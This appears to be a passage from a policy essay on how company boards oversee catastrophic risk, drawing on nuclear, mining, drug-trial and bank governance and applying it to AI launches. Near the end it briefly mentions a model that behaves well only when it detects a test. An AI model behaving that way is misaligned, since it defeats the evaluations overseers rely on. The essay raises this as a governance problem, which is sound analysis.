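| OECD | Responsibility for process safety | Training in how to govern process safety |
| COMAH Competent Authorities | "Fully conversant" with major hazards | Specific training, including for non-executives |
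| CSB | Relevant education, experience and training | Board-level training courses |
| Bank rule | Experience in managing risk at large financial firms | Nothing in the committee rule |

The Institute of Directors aims its standard at everyone who attends board meetings, which goes furthest towards competence for all.

A director who has run a refinery can tell when an answer about refineries is wrong, which a lawyer won't learn to do in a two-day course. Shaw therefore thinks that directors from other industries should sit alongside people with nuclear experience and never replace them. But expertise is narrow. A refinery manager may know little about deep-water drilling, and someone who has spent a career training AI models may know little about biological weapons. The other directors may also leave the whole subject to the expert, who on a board of nine would then need four votes from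 people who never followed the argument.

Basic training can supply those allies if it goes far enough. The British regulators set a fairly demanding standard, under which leaders should be able to talk an inspector through the site's safety report, outline the main accident scenarios and discuss a "bow-tie" diagram. It puts an accident in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right, and marks the barriers that should stop one leading to the next. A director without a chemistry degree can still point to a barrier and ask when someone last tested it. A board could read a safety case for an AI model in much the same way, one safeguard at a time.

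Most companies, though, do not yet seem to have put the training in place. Carroll's *Two Decades After Buncefield, Leadership Remains the True Safety System* draws on a survey of more than 90 oil and gas operators and on more than 30 reviews of process safety leadership at companies, which Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, carried out over three years. Buncefield was an English oil depot that exploded in 2005, which led industry and regulators to write the eight principles behind the British tool. Carroll found that senior leaders knew they were responsible for major hazards and reviewed risks regularly, but that structured training and competence requirements for them were largely absent. The evidence is rough, because Carroll chairs a forum that promotes the principles and doesn't say how many companies lacked training. Still, it suggests that after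 twenty years of voluntary guidance, many leaders who know their duty are unsure how to carry it out.

Carroll worries more about new sectors such as hydrogen and batteries, where leaders do not have decades of experience with plant failures. AI companies are in a similar position.

The OECD's list of what competent leaders do also includes deferring to the expertise of their personnel and not dismissing expert opinions. Taken literally, this would end technical challenge, because the managers' own experts nearly always support a proposal by the time it reaches the board. The advice makes more sense if directors defer readily to an expert who wants to stop but question one who wants to go ahead. The OECD admires "high reliability organisations", which stop and investigate when something merely seems wrong and accept many more false alarms as a result.

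Having both an expert and trained colleagues seems clearly better than having either alone, because the expert can recognise a bad answer and the others can understand why it is bad before they vote. Losing the expert then becomes a safety matter, and British nuclear regulation treats it as one. Shaw explains that a nuclear company must control any organisational change that may affect safety, including a change of directors.

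### Reporting lines that bypass the chief executive

Even trained directors need information about risks, and if all of it comes through the chief executive, any doubts will usually have been answered before the directors see it. The bank rule addresses this by requiring the chief risk officer, who oversees the limits on how much risk the bank takes, to report directly to both the risk committee and the chief executive. The committee must receive the officer's reports at least quarterly, and the bank must set the officer's pay so that it is consistent with an objective assessment of risk. A head of safety at an oil or AI company could have the same two reporting lines.

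The board can then get information from the chief risk officer if the chief executive withholds it, as in Adams and Ferreira's theory, but the officer may not be frank. The committee rule doesn't specify who can dismiss the chief risk officer, and an officer who expects the chief executive to make that decision will probably speak cautiously. The officer must also both report and resolve weaknesses in risk management, and so partly reports on their own work.

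Internal auditors can check that work. They are employees too, but their job is to examine how others run the company. Banks often describe the arrangement as "three lines of defense": the staff who take risks, the risk managers who set and monitor limits, and the auditors who check both. Mondaq's *OCC Proposes To Raise Threshold For Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards* describes US guidelines built on this model. The guidelines currently apply to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, but the OCC (2025), which supervises national banks, proposed raising that threshold to $700 billion to reduce the regulatory burden.

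The OECD wants leaders to ask whether their audits show that procedures control the risk, or only that people follow the procedures. Carroll also found that British companies relied too heavily on the regulator's inspections and too little on robust internal audit. AI companies would find it harder to rely on inspections, since they have far fewer inspectors.

A committee can also bypass the chief executive by holding private sessions, in which managers leave the room and it talks to the head of safety or the chief auditor alone. The bank rule, the OECD, the British regulators and the CSB don't require these sessions, and none of them explicitly gives a committee the power to summon an employee. A director's legal right to information is a separate matter. A committee that wants private sessions should hold one at every meeting. If it asks for one only when it suspects something, other staff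 will know that it does, and the head of safety will have to explain afterwards what they discussed.

Shaw recommends a less formal approach, in which a director visits the site alone in the days before a board meeting, talks to workers where they work, one at a time or in small groups, and tells the other directors what they said. Shaw considers this the most important way for a board to learn about a company's culture. Directors can also invite the regulator to a meeting, to hear its view before several layers of managers have softened it. At an AI company, which has no control room to visit, a director could spend an afternoon with the people who ran the most recent round of tests.

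### Numbers that a non-specialist can use

Boards usually see safety as a set of indicators, the most familiar being the injury rate. American companies multiply the number of recordable injuries by 200,000 and divide by the hours worked, which gives the injuries per 100 full-time workers in a year. A refinery with five injuries in a million hours has a rate of 1.0. Preventing one of those injuries, such as a slip on the stairs, would lower the rate to 0.8.

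This is almost no help in predicting whether the refinery will explode. Suppose a valve should release gas if the pressure gets too high, and such valves develop hidden faults at a rate of 2% a year. If staff test the valve every year, the last test will on average have been six months ago, so there is about a 1% chance that the valve won't open when needed. If tests slip to every three years, the chance is about 3%. If a second, independent safeguard has the same fault rate and its tests slip as far, the chance that both fail together rises from 1 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000.

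The refinery is now nine times as likely to explode when the pressure rises, but it will almost certainly get through the year without an explosion, and its injury rate won't change. A count of overdue tests would show the problem at once, and a director can understand that count without knowing how a valve works.

The CSB gives overdue inspections as an example of a "leading" indicator, one that warns of an accident before it happens. Shaw counts late maintenance as "lagging", one that only describes the past. The disagreement is mostly about labels, because a missed valve inspection is both a past failure by the maintenance department and a warning about the valve. A director needs to know whether the number concerns the equipment that would prevent the worst accident. To choose such indicators, Shaw advises starting with the risk register and the safety cases.

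Even a good indicator can become less useful when it is summarised for the board or turned into a target. Shaw has seen boards receive one red, amber or green mark for the whole of "nuclear safety", which is useless unless directors can see the figures behind it. When boards set targets for reducing reported injuries, Shaw found managers arguing at length over whether an obvious case counted, and encouraging injured people back to their normal work so that the injury wouldn't. Shaw therefore advises against linking executives' pay to such measures. Managers could also get round a target for overdue inspections by lengthening the permitted interval. The COMAH Competent Authorities suggest that leaders randomly pick some of the actions managers have marked as complete and check whether anybody did them.

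An AI company could start by counting the tests in its safety framework that staff had not finished when managers asked to launch, or the safeguards promised at the last launch that are still missing. Neither count would measure the quality of the tests, which is one reason for a board to want outside experts. But a director who sees the number of missing safeguards rise for three launches in a row can ask managers why, and they can't answer that with jargon.

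### What a committee can decide

The bank committee approves the company's risk management policies and, once a year, its plan for what to do if it runs short of cash. Managers can't put a material change to that plan into effect until the committee approves it. The full board decides how much risk of a cash shortage the company may accept. But under the rule, senior managers approve new products, and they have to consider whether the risk is within that limit.

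Directors set the limits and managers decide individual cases. This is sensible for a bank, which may introduce many products a year and can express much of its risk in dollars. It would work less well if an AI company's board approved a safety framework and left each launch to management. These frameworks seldom contain quantified limits, so whoever decides on a launch also decides, in effect, what the limits mean.

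Nuclear regulation puts more weight on the power to stop operations. Shaw notes that the company holding a site licence must be able to shut the plant down without asking its parent company. The OECD usefully asks leaders how they would first react if an operator shut down a plant that was expensive to run, since staff will already have guessed that reaction.

In a hypothetical example, an airline wants to start flying in June to a mountain airport with a short runway. Its safety committee has four independent directors. The chair is a retired accident investigator who never worked for the airline, and the others are a banker, a lawyer and a hotel executive. The head of operations tells them that nobody has been hurt in three years of flights to a similar airport, and that the crews are ready.

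Flight recorder data given to the committee also show that 24 of 400 approaches to the similar airport were too fast or too high at the point where the airline's rules require pilots to abandon the landing. Pilots abandoned six of the 24. The banker, who can't fly a plane, asks about the other 18. The head of operations replies that these were marginal cases, and the chair, who has read a lot of accident reports, asks to see them. After the managers leave, the head of safety, who reports to the committee as well as to the chief executive, mentions that the airline cut simulator training for the new route from two sessions to one to meet the June date.

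If the committee's charter lets it withhold approval, the flights wait until the pilots have had their second session. If the committee can only advise, the chair has to persuade the full board, which next meets in July.

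## Independent experts who report to the board

The chair of the airline's safety committee knew which flights to ask about. Many boards have nobody with that kind of knowledge, so the directors need a specialist to tell them what to ask about, preferably one whose career doesn't depend on the head of operations. Nuclear, mining and drug companies all use such specialists. The company usually chooses them, pays them and is free to ignore what they recommend, so their influence depends largely on the consequences the company faces for ignoring them.

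### Refusing a nuclear safety committee's advice

A company that holds a British nuclear site licence must have a nuclear safety committee. Unlike the committees of directors that Shaw describes, it consists of at least seven specialists, most of whom can be the company's own staff. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects the company to bring the committee its safety cases and its most safety-significant plant modifications.

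The committee must have at least one independent member, and a meeting needs five members present, including an independent one. ONR's inspection guidance, last updated in March 2026, defines independence mostly in financial terms. Members are not independent if they benefit from the company beyond their committee fees, which rules out employees, directors, contractors and consultants. A committee of six employees and one outsider would still satisfy the licence condition, although inspectors look for an appropriate balance.

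The committee can't stop anything. ONR doesn't even want companies to ask for its approval, because that could undermine its role as an adviser. But rejecting its advice takes some effort:

1. The committee records its advice in the minutes, and the company sends ONR a full record within 14 days of the meeting.
2. The board or senior managers decide what to do with the advice and tell the committee's chair.
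3. If the company intends to reject any part of it, it must notify ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons.
4. The minutes of the meeting that rejected the advice must also record those reasons.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can itself stop work on a site, so managers who reject the advice have to defend their decision to a regulator that understands the subject and can overrule them. Even a director who can't judge the advice can ask to see the letter managers would send to ONR, and ask them whether they would be comfortable signing it.

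The procedure has a gap, though, because ONR counts a committee's point as "advice" only if ignoring it could seriously harm nuclear safety or breach the licence. The company can reject the committee's other points without notifying anyone. Managers who dislike a recommendation therefore have a reason to persuade the committee to record it only as a point for consideration, and a committee that includes six employees might agree.

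ONR must approve the committee's terms of reference and any later change to them, so a company can't narrow the committee's remit on its own after a difficult meeting. ONR can also veto a member, but the licence condition doesn't require the company to explain why it has dropped one. Urgent proposals have a separate procedure, which ONR allows only for genuine safety reasons and not for commercial convenience. Otherwise, companies would probably treat every proposal with a deadline as urgent.

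The committee relies on papers the company prepares, and ONR says the committee should not be responsible for checking them in detail. It is supposed to look more widely, at staffing, outsourcing, safety culture and whether the company measures the right things, which a board may find more useful than another check of the calculations. But ONR accepts a committee that reports to "the Board and/or senior management", so directors who want to hear from it should make sure its chair reports to them.

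### American plants and their peers

US nuclear plants have used several layers of review. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes a group of at least five full-time engineers who work at the plant but report to a senior technical official elsewhere in the company who is outside the management chain for power production. The engineers are employees, but the plant manager can't promote or dismiss them. Operators have also had off-site committees of senior specialists, from headquarters and from outside the company, who review how a plant is performing.

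The industry has tried to reduce the second of these. NEI's *Streamlined Use of Off-Site Review Committee*, a bulletin from the industry's trade association, set out a plan to remove the committee from the formal licensing requirements. Companies would then scale it down to whatever they needed to satisfy an objective of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a body the industry set up after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. A committee that meets only because the licence requires it may waste everyone's time, but a company that sets its own level of oversight will be tempted to reduce it when money is short, and the board should worry most at those times.

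INPO's own evaluations are the best-known American form of outside review. Teams that include staff from other companies' plants have traditionally visited each plant about every two years to watch people work and compare what they see with INPO's performance objectives. The visiting staff are hard to fool because they run similar plants themselves. INPO then gives the plant a grade and reports to its chief executive. It keeps its evaluations confidential, which encourages candour, and the industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account, so a bad grade costs the company money.

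A non-specialist director can also use a grade, as long as the chief executive passes on the report behind it. INPO has close ties to the government as well as the industry. It helped write the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), in which the United States reports to other countries on its nuclear safety.

### Review boards for mine waste dams

Tailings are the ground-up rock and water left over after a mine extracts its metal. Mines usually store them behind dams that they keep raising as the waste accumulates, so engineers may still be changing a dam's design twenty years after construction began. After the Brumadinho dam in Brazil collapsed in 2019, an international review produced the *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management* in 2020. Companies adopt it voluntarily, though investors and the main mining association press them to do so.

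The company must appoint an Independent Tailings Review Board if a dam's failure would have "very high" or "extreme" consequences, for instance because it could kill more than ten people. For other dams, it may appoint a single senior reviewer instead. The reviewers follow the dam from planning to closure, and they must not have been directly involved in designing or operating it. They also certify in writing that they follow engineers' best practices for avoiding conflicts of interest.

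This definition of independence concerns involvement with the dam, whereas ONR's concerns financial ties to the company. An engineer who designed another dam for the same company could apparently qualify, subject to that written promise. The standard is stricter about a separate safety review, which the most dangerous dams must undergo at least every five years, because the same contractor can't carry out two in a row. Reviewers have less reason to be lenient when the company can't hire them for the next review.

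These review boards report to the "Accountable Executive", not to the board of directors. The Global Tailings Review created this role, and whoever holds it answers to the chief executive for the safety of the dams. The Accountable Executive must communicate regularly with the directors, and either side can start the conversation. One clear advantage of this arrangement is that an executive who received a warning can't later deny knowing about it. But bad news about a dam reaches the directors through the person responsible for that dam. The standard also has no equivalent of the letter to ONR. A mining company's directors could fix most of this by asking for the reviewers' unedited reports and meeting the review board's chair once a year.

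### Fourteen years of advice at TEPCO

In September 2012, after the March 2011 accident at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, the Japanese utility TEPCO set up the Nuclear Reform Monitoring Committee to advise its board. Dale Klein, a former head of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, chaired the committee, with Barbara Judge, the honorary chairman of Britain's atomic energy authority, as his deputy. According to Eco-Business' *TEPCO's nuclear reform monitoring committee launched*, the five members also included TEPCO's own chairman, who was partly responsible for the reforms the committee was supposed to monitor. A former TEPCO executive led the secretariat.

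The committee was outspoken at first. In December 2012 the Taipei Times (2012) reported Klein's comment that accurate information had initially been hard to get from TEPCO. The following July TEPCO admitted that radioactive groundwater had leaked outside the plant and that it had delayed releasing the test results. AFP's *Nuke experts blast Fukushima operator over toxic leaks* (2013) describes Klein's response at a meeting in Tokyo, where he told the company, "These actions indicate that you don't know what you are doing," and added that it had no plan. Judge said she was "disappointed and distressed". Few directors would say such things in public about a company they serve, but the committee could because its members' reputations did not depend on TEPCO's.

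Members also told TEPCO's chairman and chief executive privately that the company needed a plan for the contaminated water. Klein called that meeting "less than friendly", according to *Tepco Urged to Manage Water Weeks Before Recent Leak*, a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists. Some weeks later, 300 tonnes of radioactive water leaked. The committee had identified the right problem, but TEPCO either didn't act on the warning or didn't have enough time to.

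TEPCO's *Establishment of the Nuclear Safety Oversight Office* (2013) announced an internal watchdog directly under the board, and TEPCO chose John Crofts, a British safety specialist, to lead it. The office came from a reform plan that TEPCO wrote and the committee reviewed, so it is hard to tell how much credit the committee deserves. TEPCO later made Crofts its chief nuclear safety officer as well, which JAIF, a Japanese nuclear industry association, describes as an executive position. He then had to help run nuclear safety while telling the board how well the company was running it, so he was partly reporting on his own work, much like the bank risk officers. After another lapse, TEPCO also promised to publish all its radiation measurements from the plant and let outsiders assess its disclosures.

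The committee's tone softened over the years. In 2015, Klein told foreign journalists that this lapse shouldn't obscure the company's progress (TEPCO, *Disclosure Lapse Shouldn't Obscure Fukushima Progress, but Company Must Do Better*, 2015). The committee then reviewed TEPCO's self-assessment, with help from a former chief nuclear officer of an American utility. World Nuclear News' *Advisory committee reports on Tepco's self-assessment* states that the committee found significant progress and made recommendations on training managers and extending the safety culture to contractors.

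In February 2020 the committee told the board that it had seen "great progress" and commended managers for finding and correcting weaknesses. Its letter, which TEPCO reproduced in a progress report, responded to a report TEPCO had presented that day. The committee had planned to meet every two or three months. The February 2020 meeting was its 17th in a little over seven years, or about one every five and a half months, and the previous one had been a year earlier.

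From the next month, parts of TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant had no effective way to detect intruders. The Japanese regulator concluded in 2021 that equipment had failed and that TEPCO's substitutes had not worked at several locations since March 2020. It gave the lapses its most serious rating and barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator bans fuel loading at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa*. The committee had just praised TEPCO's ability to correct its own weaknesses, yet TEPCO left this one uncorrected for almost a year. It would be unfair to blame the committee for missing the failure, which began after it wrote and in an area its letter didn't cover. TEPCO (2021) had a different committee, made up entirely of outsiders, check its explanation of what had gone wrong.

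The monitoring committee later did more of its own inspection. In May 2024 one of its members led a team of four on a five-day visit to Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. The Nuclear Reform Monitoring Committee's *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Power Station Unit 7 Restart Preparations Status Report* (2024) found no safety concerns, but noted that about 40% of the operators had never run a working reactor and that a review after a simulator exercise had departed from procedure. A director with no nuclear training could ask managers about both.

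Nuclear News' *Japan's TEPCO resumes operations; Monday earthquake triggers response* (2026) reported that Unit 6, another reactor at the plant, returned to commercial operation in April 2026. It was the first TEPCO reactor to do so since the accident. On August 27 the board voted to disband the committee from the end of September. TEPCO's *Disbandment of the Nuclear Reform Monitoring Committee* (2026) states that the committee had fulfilled its objectives, but the Japanese version, *原子力改革監視委員会の廃止について* (2026), states only that it had "largely" done so. TEPCO may have been right to end a temporary committee after fourteen years. But a board that can abolish its adviser at any time can use that power to refuse advice without having to explain why.

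### Drug trials, where the company knows less

In a large drug trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug and who is getting the comparison treatment. The company sponsoring the trial usually doesn't know either until the trial ends. This means nobody running the trial could tell if the drug were killing people, so sponsors appoint a data monitoring committee, typically doctors and at least one statistician, to review the results during the trial.

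A statistician outside the sponsor's trial team prepares a report comparing the two groups. The committee first meets the sponsor's staff to discuss matters such as recruitment, then studies the comparison without them. Afterwards it recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. If it recommends continuing, the sponsor normally learns nothing else.

In December 2006 Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug, on about 15,000 patients. Half took it with an older drug, and half took the older drug alone. The trial's independent safety committee found 82 deaths among the patients taking torcetrapib and 51 among the others, and recommended stopping. Pfizer stopped the trial that day, two days after its chief executive had praised the drug to investors.

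A non-specialist can follow the reasoning. If torcetrapib had made no difference to the risk of death, each of the 133 deaths would have been about equally likely to occur in either group. Chance alone would then put 82 or more of them in the torcetrapib group in only about one in 200 such trials.

Committees check a trial's results several times, and each check is another chance to mistake luck for a real effect, so they can't stop the trial whenever a result looks unlikely to be due to chance. If a drug has no effect and a committee stops at any result that chance alone would produce 5% of the time, it has a 5% chance of stopping wrongly after one check, but about 14% after five. Statisticians therefore set a stricter limit for stopping at the early checks and write it down before the trial begins. The committee may still use its judgement, but nobody can change the limit after seeing the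 data.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the sponsor has formal authority and the committee has real authority, because only the committee is informed. The sponsor can legally refuse a recommendation to stop, but few companies would want to keep giving people a drug after experts had warned that it might be killing them, and then have to explain this to regulators and eventually to a court.

### How the designs compare

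In all these designs, the company under review normally pays the experts. The designs differ more in what the experts see and in what happens after a refusal.

| | British nuclear committee | Tailings review board | TEPCO's committee | Drug trial committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Company, with a regulator's veto | Company | TEPCO | Sponsor |
| What members see | Papers from the company | The dam's design, monitoring data and risk management | Mostly TEPCO's reports, later also the site | Results hidden from the sponsor |
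| Scope | All activities that affect nuclear safety | One dam, from planning to closure | Reform of the company's nuclear business | One trial |
| Publication | Minutes go to the regulator | Reviewers need not publish | Public reports and press conferences | Usually nothing until the trial stops |
| If the company refuses | It must give the regulator its reasons | No duty to notify a regulator | Members can criticise it publicly | Sponsor decides, but US regulators advise it to report safety recommendations |

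TEPCO's committee had the widest scope of the four but, at least in its early years, the least access, and nobody can judge a whole company's culture from a presentation every few months. The drug trial committee has the narrowest scope and the best access, and it seems to be the most powerful, although it can't give orders.

Klein's public outburst in 2013 probably put more pressure on TEPCO than a private letter would have, but engineers become careful about what they say to an expert who may go to the press. ONR's arrangement avoids much of this problem because the minutes go to people who can act on them rather than to reporters.

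### Experts who depend on the industry they review

The main objection to using independent experts is that people who know enough to review a nuclear plant or a dam have nearly always earned their living in the same industry and expect to keep doing so. A reviewer who stops one company's project may find that other companies no longer hire them. Even a scrupulous reviewer may share the assumptions of the people under review, a kind of bias that Goldman thought was the hardest for an outsider to notice.

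The Global Tailings Management Institute, which oversees the tailings standard, shows how hard this is to avoid. *Independent tailings management body launched to oversee conformance with global standard* (Engineering News) described a plan for a nine-person board, funding from fees, and an independent chair and deputy, one of whom would come from industry. When the institute appointed its first board in 2025, the chair was Mark Cutifani, a former chief executive of the mining company Anglo American. *Global Tailings Management Institute appoints first board* (Saha, 2025) reports that his deputy was a senior vice-president at AECOM, an engineering company. Both probably know a great deal about dams, but someone who lives downstream of one might not consider them independent.

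Several safeguards are meant to keep these experts independent, such as ONR's test of independence and the tailings standard's ban on consecutive safety reviews by the same contractor. Members of a nuclear safety committee must also declare conflicts at the start of a meeting, and TEPCO and Britain's nuclear companies can look abroad for people who don't compete for local work. BP has also brought in independent experts after accidents.

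These safeguards work fairly well against a reviewer's fear of losing a contract. They do much less about shared assumptions, since a new reviewer from the same profession will tend to overlook the same things. A written limit seems to help more with shared assumptions than another rule about conflicts of interest. Even if everyone on a drug trial committee admired the sponsor, the committee would still have to explain why it let the trial continue after deaths exceeded the limit it had agreed to.

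A board can also make it harder to punish the experts for their findings. It could appoint them for a fixed term, pay the full fee whatever they find, and require a vote of the independent directors to remove them early. These protections would cost very little, but none of the designs described here requires all three.

### What could work at an AI company

Several of these features don't depend on what is under review, and an AI company's board could adopt them next month. It could forbid changes to an adviser's terms of reference without the independent directors' consent. It could require managers who want to launch against the adviser's recommendation to put their reasons in writing first. It could also let managers skip the review only for an urgent safety fix, and never in response to a competitor's release.

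However, much of the British procedure's force comes from the regulator that receives the letter. For a similar effect, an AI company might have to send its reasons to a group of trustees or publish them. If the letter goes only to the board that has just approved the launch, it will do little except provide a record for any later inquiry.

A more ambitious option, based on the drug trial design, is for outside testers to keep a set of tests that the company's staff never see, so that nobody can train a model to pass them. The testers could send the results to directors and managers at the same time, so that directors would have at least one piece of evidence that didn't depend on managers. The assessors now inside OpenAI and the outside reviewers that Anthropic uses could in principle work this way, provided that their findings arrive before the launch.

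Other features depend on knowledge that AI researchers don't yet have. Dam engineers can calculate a slope's safety margin against sliding, and they broadly agree on how large it should be. INPO's teams compare a plant with written objectives based on decades of operating experience. The committee in Pfizer's trial had a comparison group and was counting deaths, which leave little room for interpretation.

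An AI board could still agree on a limit in advance, for example that a launch stops if the model breaks into any of 20 test systems. If it breaks into none, its true success rate could be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level, even if the test systems closely resemble real ones. For dangers such as a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, experts don't agree on what to count.

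Two competent reviewers may reach opposite conclusions about the same model, with no standard to settle the matter. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) asks the chair of a nuclear safety committee to record differences of professional opinion. An AI company's directors need that record even more, because a summary such as "the reviewers were broadly satisfied" could mean that all four reviewers agreed, or that three outvoted the only one who had worked on the problem.

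## Statistical and interview studies of bank risk committees

At large US banks, a board risk committee handles decisions such as what to do when two reviewers disagree. It is normally hard to tell whether having a committee makes a bank safer, because companies that choose to have one differ from companies that don't. Researchers got an unusually good chance to study this after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, following the financial crisis. The act gave publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets until July 2015 to set up a risk committee. Some already had one, and the rest were required to create one.

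Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues found in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (2026) that only 20% of banks above the threshold had a risk committee in 2003. The share passed 45% in 2007 and 90% in 2014.

### Banks that had no choice

The crisis ended in the meantime and most banks became safer anyway, so it would be misleading to simply compare the banks that the law forced to set up a committee before and after the change. Researchers usually correct for this with difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at similar banks that already had a committee. Suppose the typical daily swing in share prices falls from 3% to 2% at the forced banks and from 3.5% to 2.5% at the others. Both groups improved by one percentage point, so the estimated effect of the new committees is zero.

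Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, applied this method to 52 large banks, 38 of which had a risk committee in 2010. They measured risk mainly by the volatility of a bank's daily share returns, and also by "tail risk", the average loss on the worst 5% of trading days (about 13 days a year). Risk fell in both groups. It fell slightly more at the banks that already had committees, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

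The method assumes that, without the law, risk would have changed by the same amount in both groups. That is doubtful, because risk had risen more during the crisis at the banks that already had committees, so it had further to fall. This could have hidden a real benefit at the banks the law forced to set up committees. However, the main result stayed the same when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009.

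They also used regression discontinuity, which compares banks on either side of the $10 billion threshold. A bank with $11 billion in assets is much like one with $9 billion, except that the law requires only the larger bank to have a committee. If committees reduce risk, risk should drop suddenly at the threshold. The researchers found no such drop, but their comparison included banks with assets from $3 billion to $17 billion, some of which were not very alike.

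The published version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, reached the same conclusion. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports 120 variations of the analysis, covering both committees and chief risk officers. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of them, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in the other 83%. With the usual 5% cut-off, chance alone would produce about 2.5% in each direction, so the reductions look like luck. The increases may not be luck, but the tests overlap so much that one odd pattern in the data could show up in many of them.

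In the 2019 version, volatility rose by 23% of its median level at banks that the law forced to appoint a chief risk officer, relative to the other banks, but there were only four such banks. The researchers also cite Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks took on more risk, as measured by their use of derivatives, after hiring a chief risk officer. Pernell and her colleagues attribute this to "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to do something risky.

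Fourteen forced banks is also a small sample. If researchers only compared the average change in risk at 14 banks with the average at 38, they would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it were at least about 0.9 standard deviations, nearly as large as the ordinary variation between banks. The real analysis used several years of data and many control variables, so it was probably more sensitive, but it could still have missed a modest benefit.

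The study also provides little evidence of how good the committees were. Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell from published biographies whether a committee had the risk expert that the law requires. They therefore counted a committee that couldn't follow a risk report the same as one led by a former chief risk officer.

### A study that found a reduction

Jiang and Ji (2023), in *Risk management committee and bank performance*, studied the same law and found that committees did reduce risk. They also found better loans and higher profits. Risk fell more when a committee had more independent members, was larger and met more often.

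The researchers combined difference-in-differences with an instrumental variable, a factor that pushes banks towards having a risk committee but doesn't affect their risk in any other way. They then looked only at the committees that existed because of that push, which leaves out a bank's own reasons for wanting one.

Besides requiring risk committees, Dodd-Frank introduced stress tests, in which banks estimate their losses in a severe downturn, and restricted some kinds of trading. If those measures made banks safer, an analysis based on the law could attribute their effect to the committees. Balasubramanyan and colleagues reduce this problem in their main comparison, where both groups of banks were large and subject to the Act.

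Supervision as a whole seems to matter. Yilmaz (2023) found that risk rose at large banks after a 2018 law relaxed their oversight. But other changes could have hidden a benefit from risk committees. *Lending and risk controls for BHCs after the Dodd–Frank act* (Degl'Innocenti, Zhou and Zhou, 2023) suggests that complex banks may have made worse loans and weakened their risk management after 2010.

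The finding of no effect deserves more weight, because Balasubramanyan and colleagues reached it by two methods and Stulz and colleagues also found no reduction at banks that were forced to form a committee. The committees may still have been useful. *Audit Committee Oversight and Bank Financial Reporting Quality* (Chronopoulos, Rempoutsika and Wilson, 2023) found that banks' financial reporting improved when the law made them separate risk from audit, a benefit that share prices may not reflect. Drexel University's LeBow College of Business (2023), in a summary of the work by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, also mentions the possibility that the banks with the most to gain already had a committee.

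### When a committee is worth having

Stulz and colleagues develop that possibility into a theory. Directors can't observe a bank's risk directly, so they rely on numbers from managers. If the bank mainly lends to local people and small firms, the important numbers are ones such as loan losses, which the audit committee can already check. A bank that trades derivatives depends instead on forward-looking estimates, which have no equivalent of the accounting rules for loan losses. One such estimate is "value at risk", the largest loss the bank expects at a given level of confidence.

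Someone therefore has to check that the estimates cover every important risk and that traders stay within their limits. A committee is worth having once this takes more time and knowledge than the full board has. But the other directors may then stop thinking about risk, and the committee's members may keep information to themselves or vote as a bloc.

The theory predicts that large, complex banks with little capital to absorb losses will choose to have a risk committee, and data from 2006 are broadly consistent with this. The theory also allows that a bank may lack a committee for worse reasons, such as a chief executive who dislikes scrutiny. One chair told the researchers that a former chief executive had resisted a risk committee and that the bank set one up only under the next chief executive. In the data, boards with more directors who had joined under the current chief executive were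 less likely to have a committee, but only in one version of the analysis.

The theory does not imply that a committee will reduce risk, because directors who trust their numbers more might let the bank take more risk. Stulz and colleagues therefore also look at the Sharpe ratio, which divides a share's return above the safe interest rate by its volatility. A bank whose shares return 8% above the safe rate with 20% volatility has a ratio of 0.4. If that return rises to 12% and volatility to 24%, the bank is riskier, but the ratio rises to 0.5 because shareholders get more return for each unit of risk.

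The researchers first checked whether risk committees had helped banks in the crisis. Of the 61 banks above the threshold in 2006, 24 had a risk committee. Those 24 did no better than the other 37 in 2007 and 2008 on volatility, tail risk, bad loans or share returns, and their return on assets was lower. The researchers then followed banks from 2003 to 2018, treating committees that started before 2010 as voluntary and later ones as mandatory.

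| | Voluntary committees | Forced committees |
|---|---|---|
| After the bank set one up | Lower tail risk, but higher volatility and lower returns | No significant change on any measure |
| Where more members had risk expertise | Fewer bad loans and a higher Sharpe ratio | Higher loan losses, but also higher profits |

For voluntary committees, going from no expert members to half was associated with a fairly large fall in bad loans, equal to 0.25% of assets, when the average for banks with committees was 0.5%. But the researchers defined expertise loosely. They counted members as experts if they had worked with a risk committee elsewhere, had been another company's finance chief or treasurer, or just held an MBA.

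A bank that sets up a committee and fills it with qualified people before it has to is probably careful in other ways too, which could explain its better loans. The result also depends on how the researchers did the analysis. In Stulz's summary of an earlier version of the paper with the same title, banks with a committee showed no sign of lower risk or better performance.

### What the chairs said

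In 2017 one of the researchers interviewed 19 chairs of risk committees, 14 of them at banks, for an average of more than two hours each. Most of the chairs were not risk specialists. Only one had been a chief risk officer, and several were running another company at the time.

All 18 chairs who answered the question said their main source of information was the bank's own chief risk officer, and most spoke to the officer by phone as well as in person. "You have to be comfortable that you can pick up the phone," one said, adding that no chief risk officer could last if the committee's chair began to doubt that the officer was being straightforward. Some committees also have formal power over the officer's appointment and removal. In 2020, Bank of America's committee approved these decisions, and Huntington Bancshares' committee made them itself. The bank rule doesn't require either arrangement.

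The researchers also had two AI models classify the 14 bank transcripts. In every transcript with a clear answer, committee members spoke with the chief risk officer without the chief executive, and about more than the agenda. Most committees also held private sessions with the officer. Stulz and colleagues conclude that the committees actively monitor managers and don't just approve their proposals.

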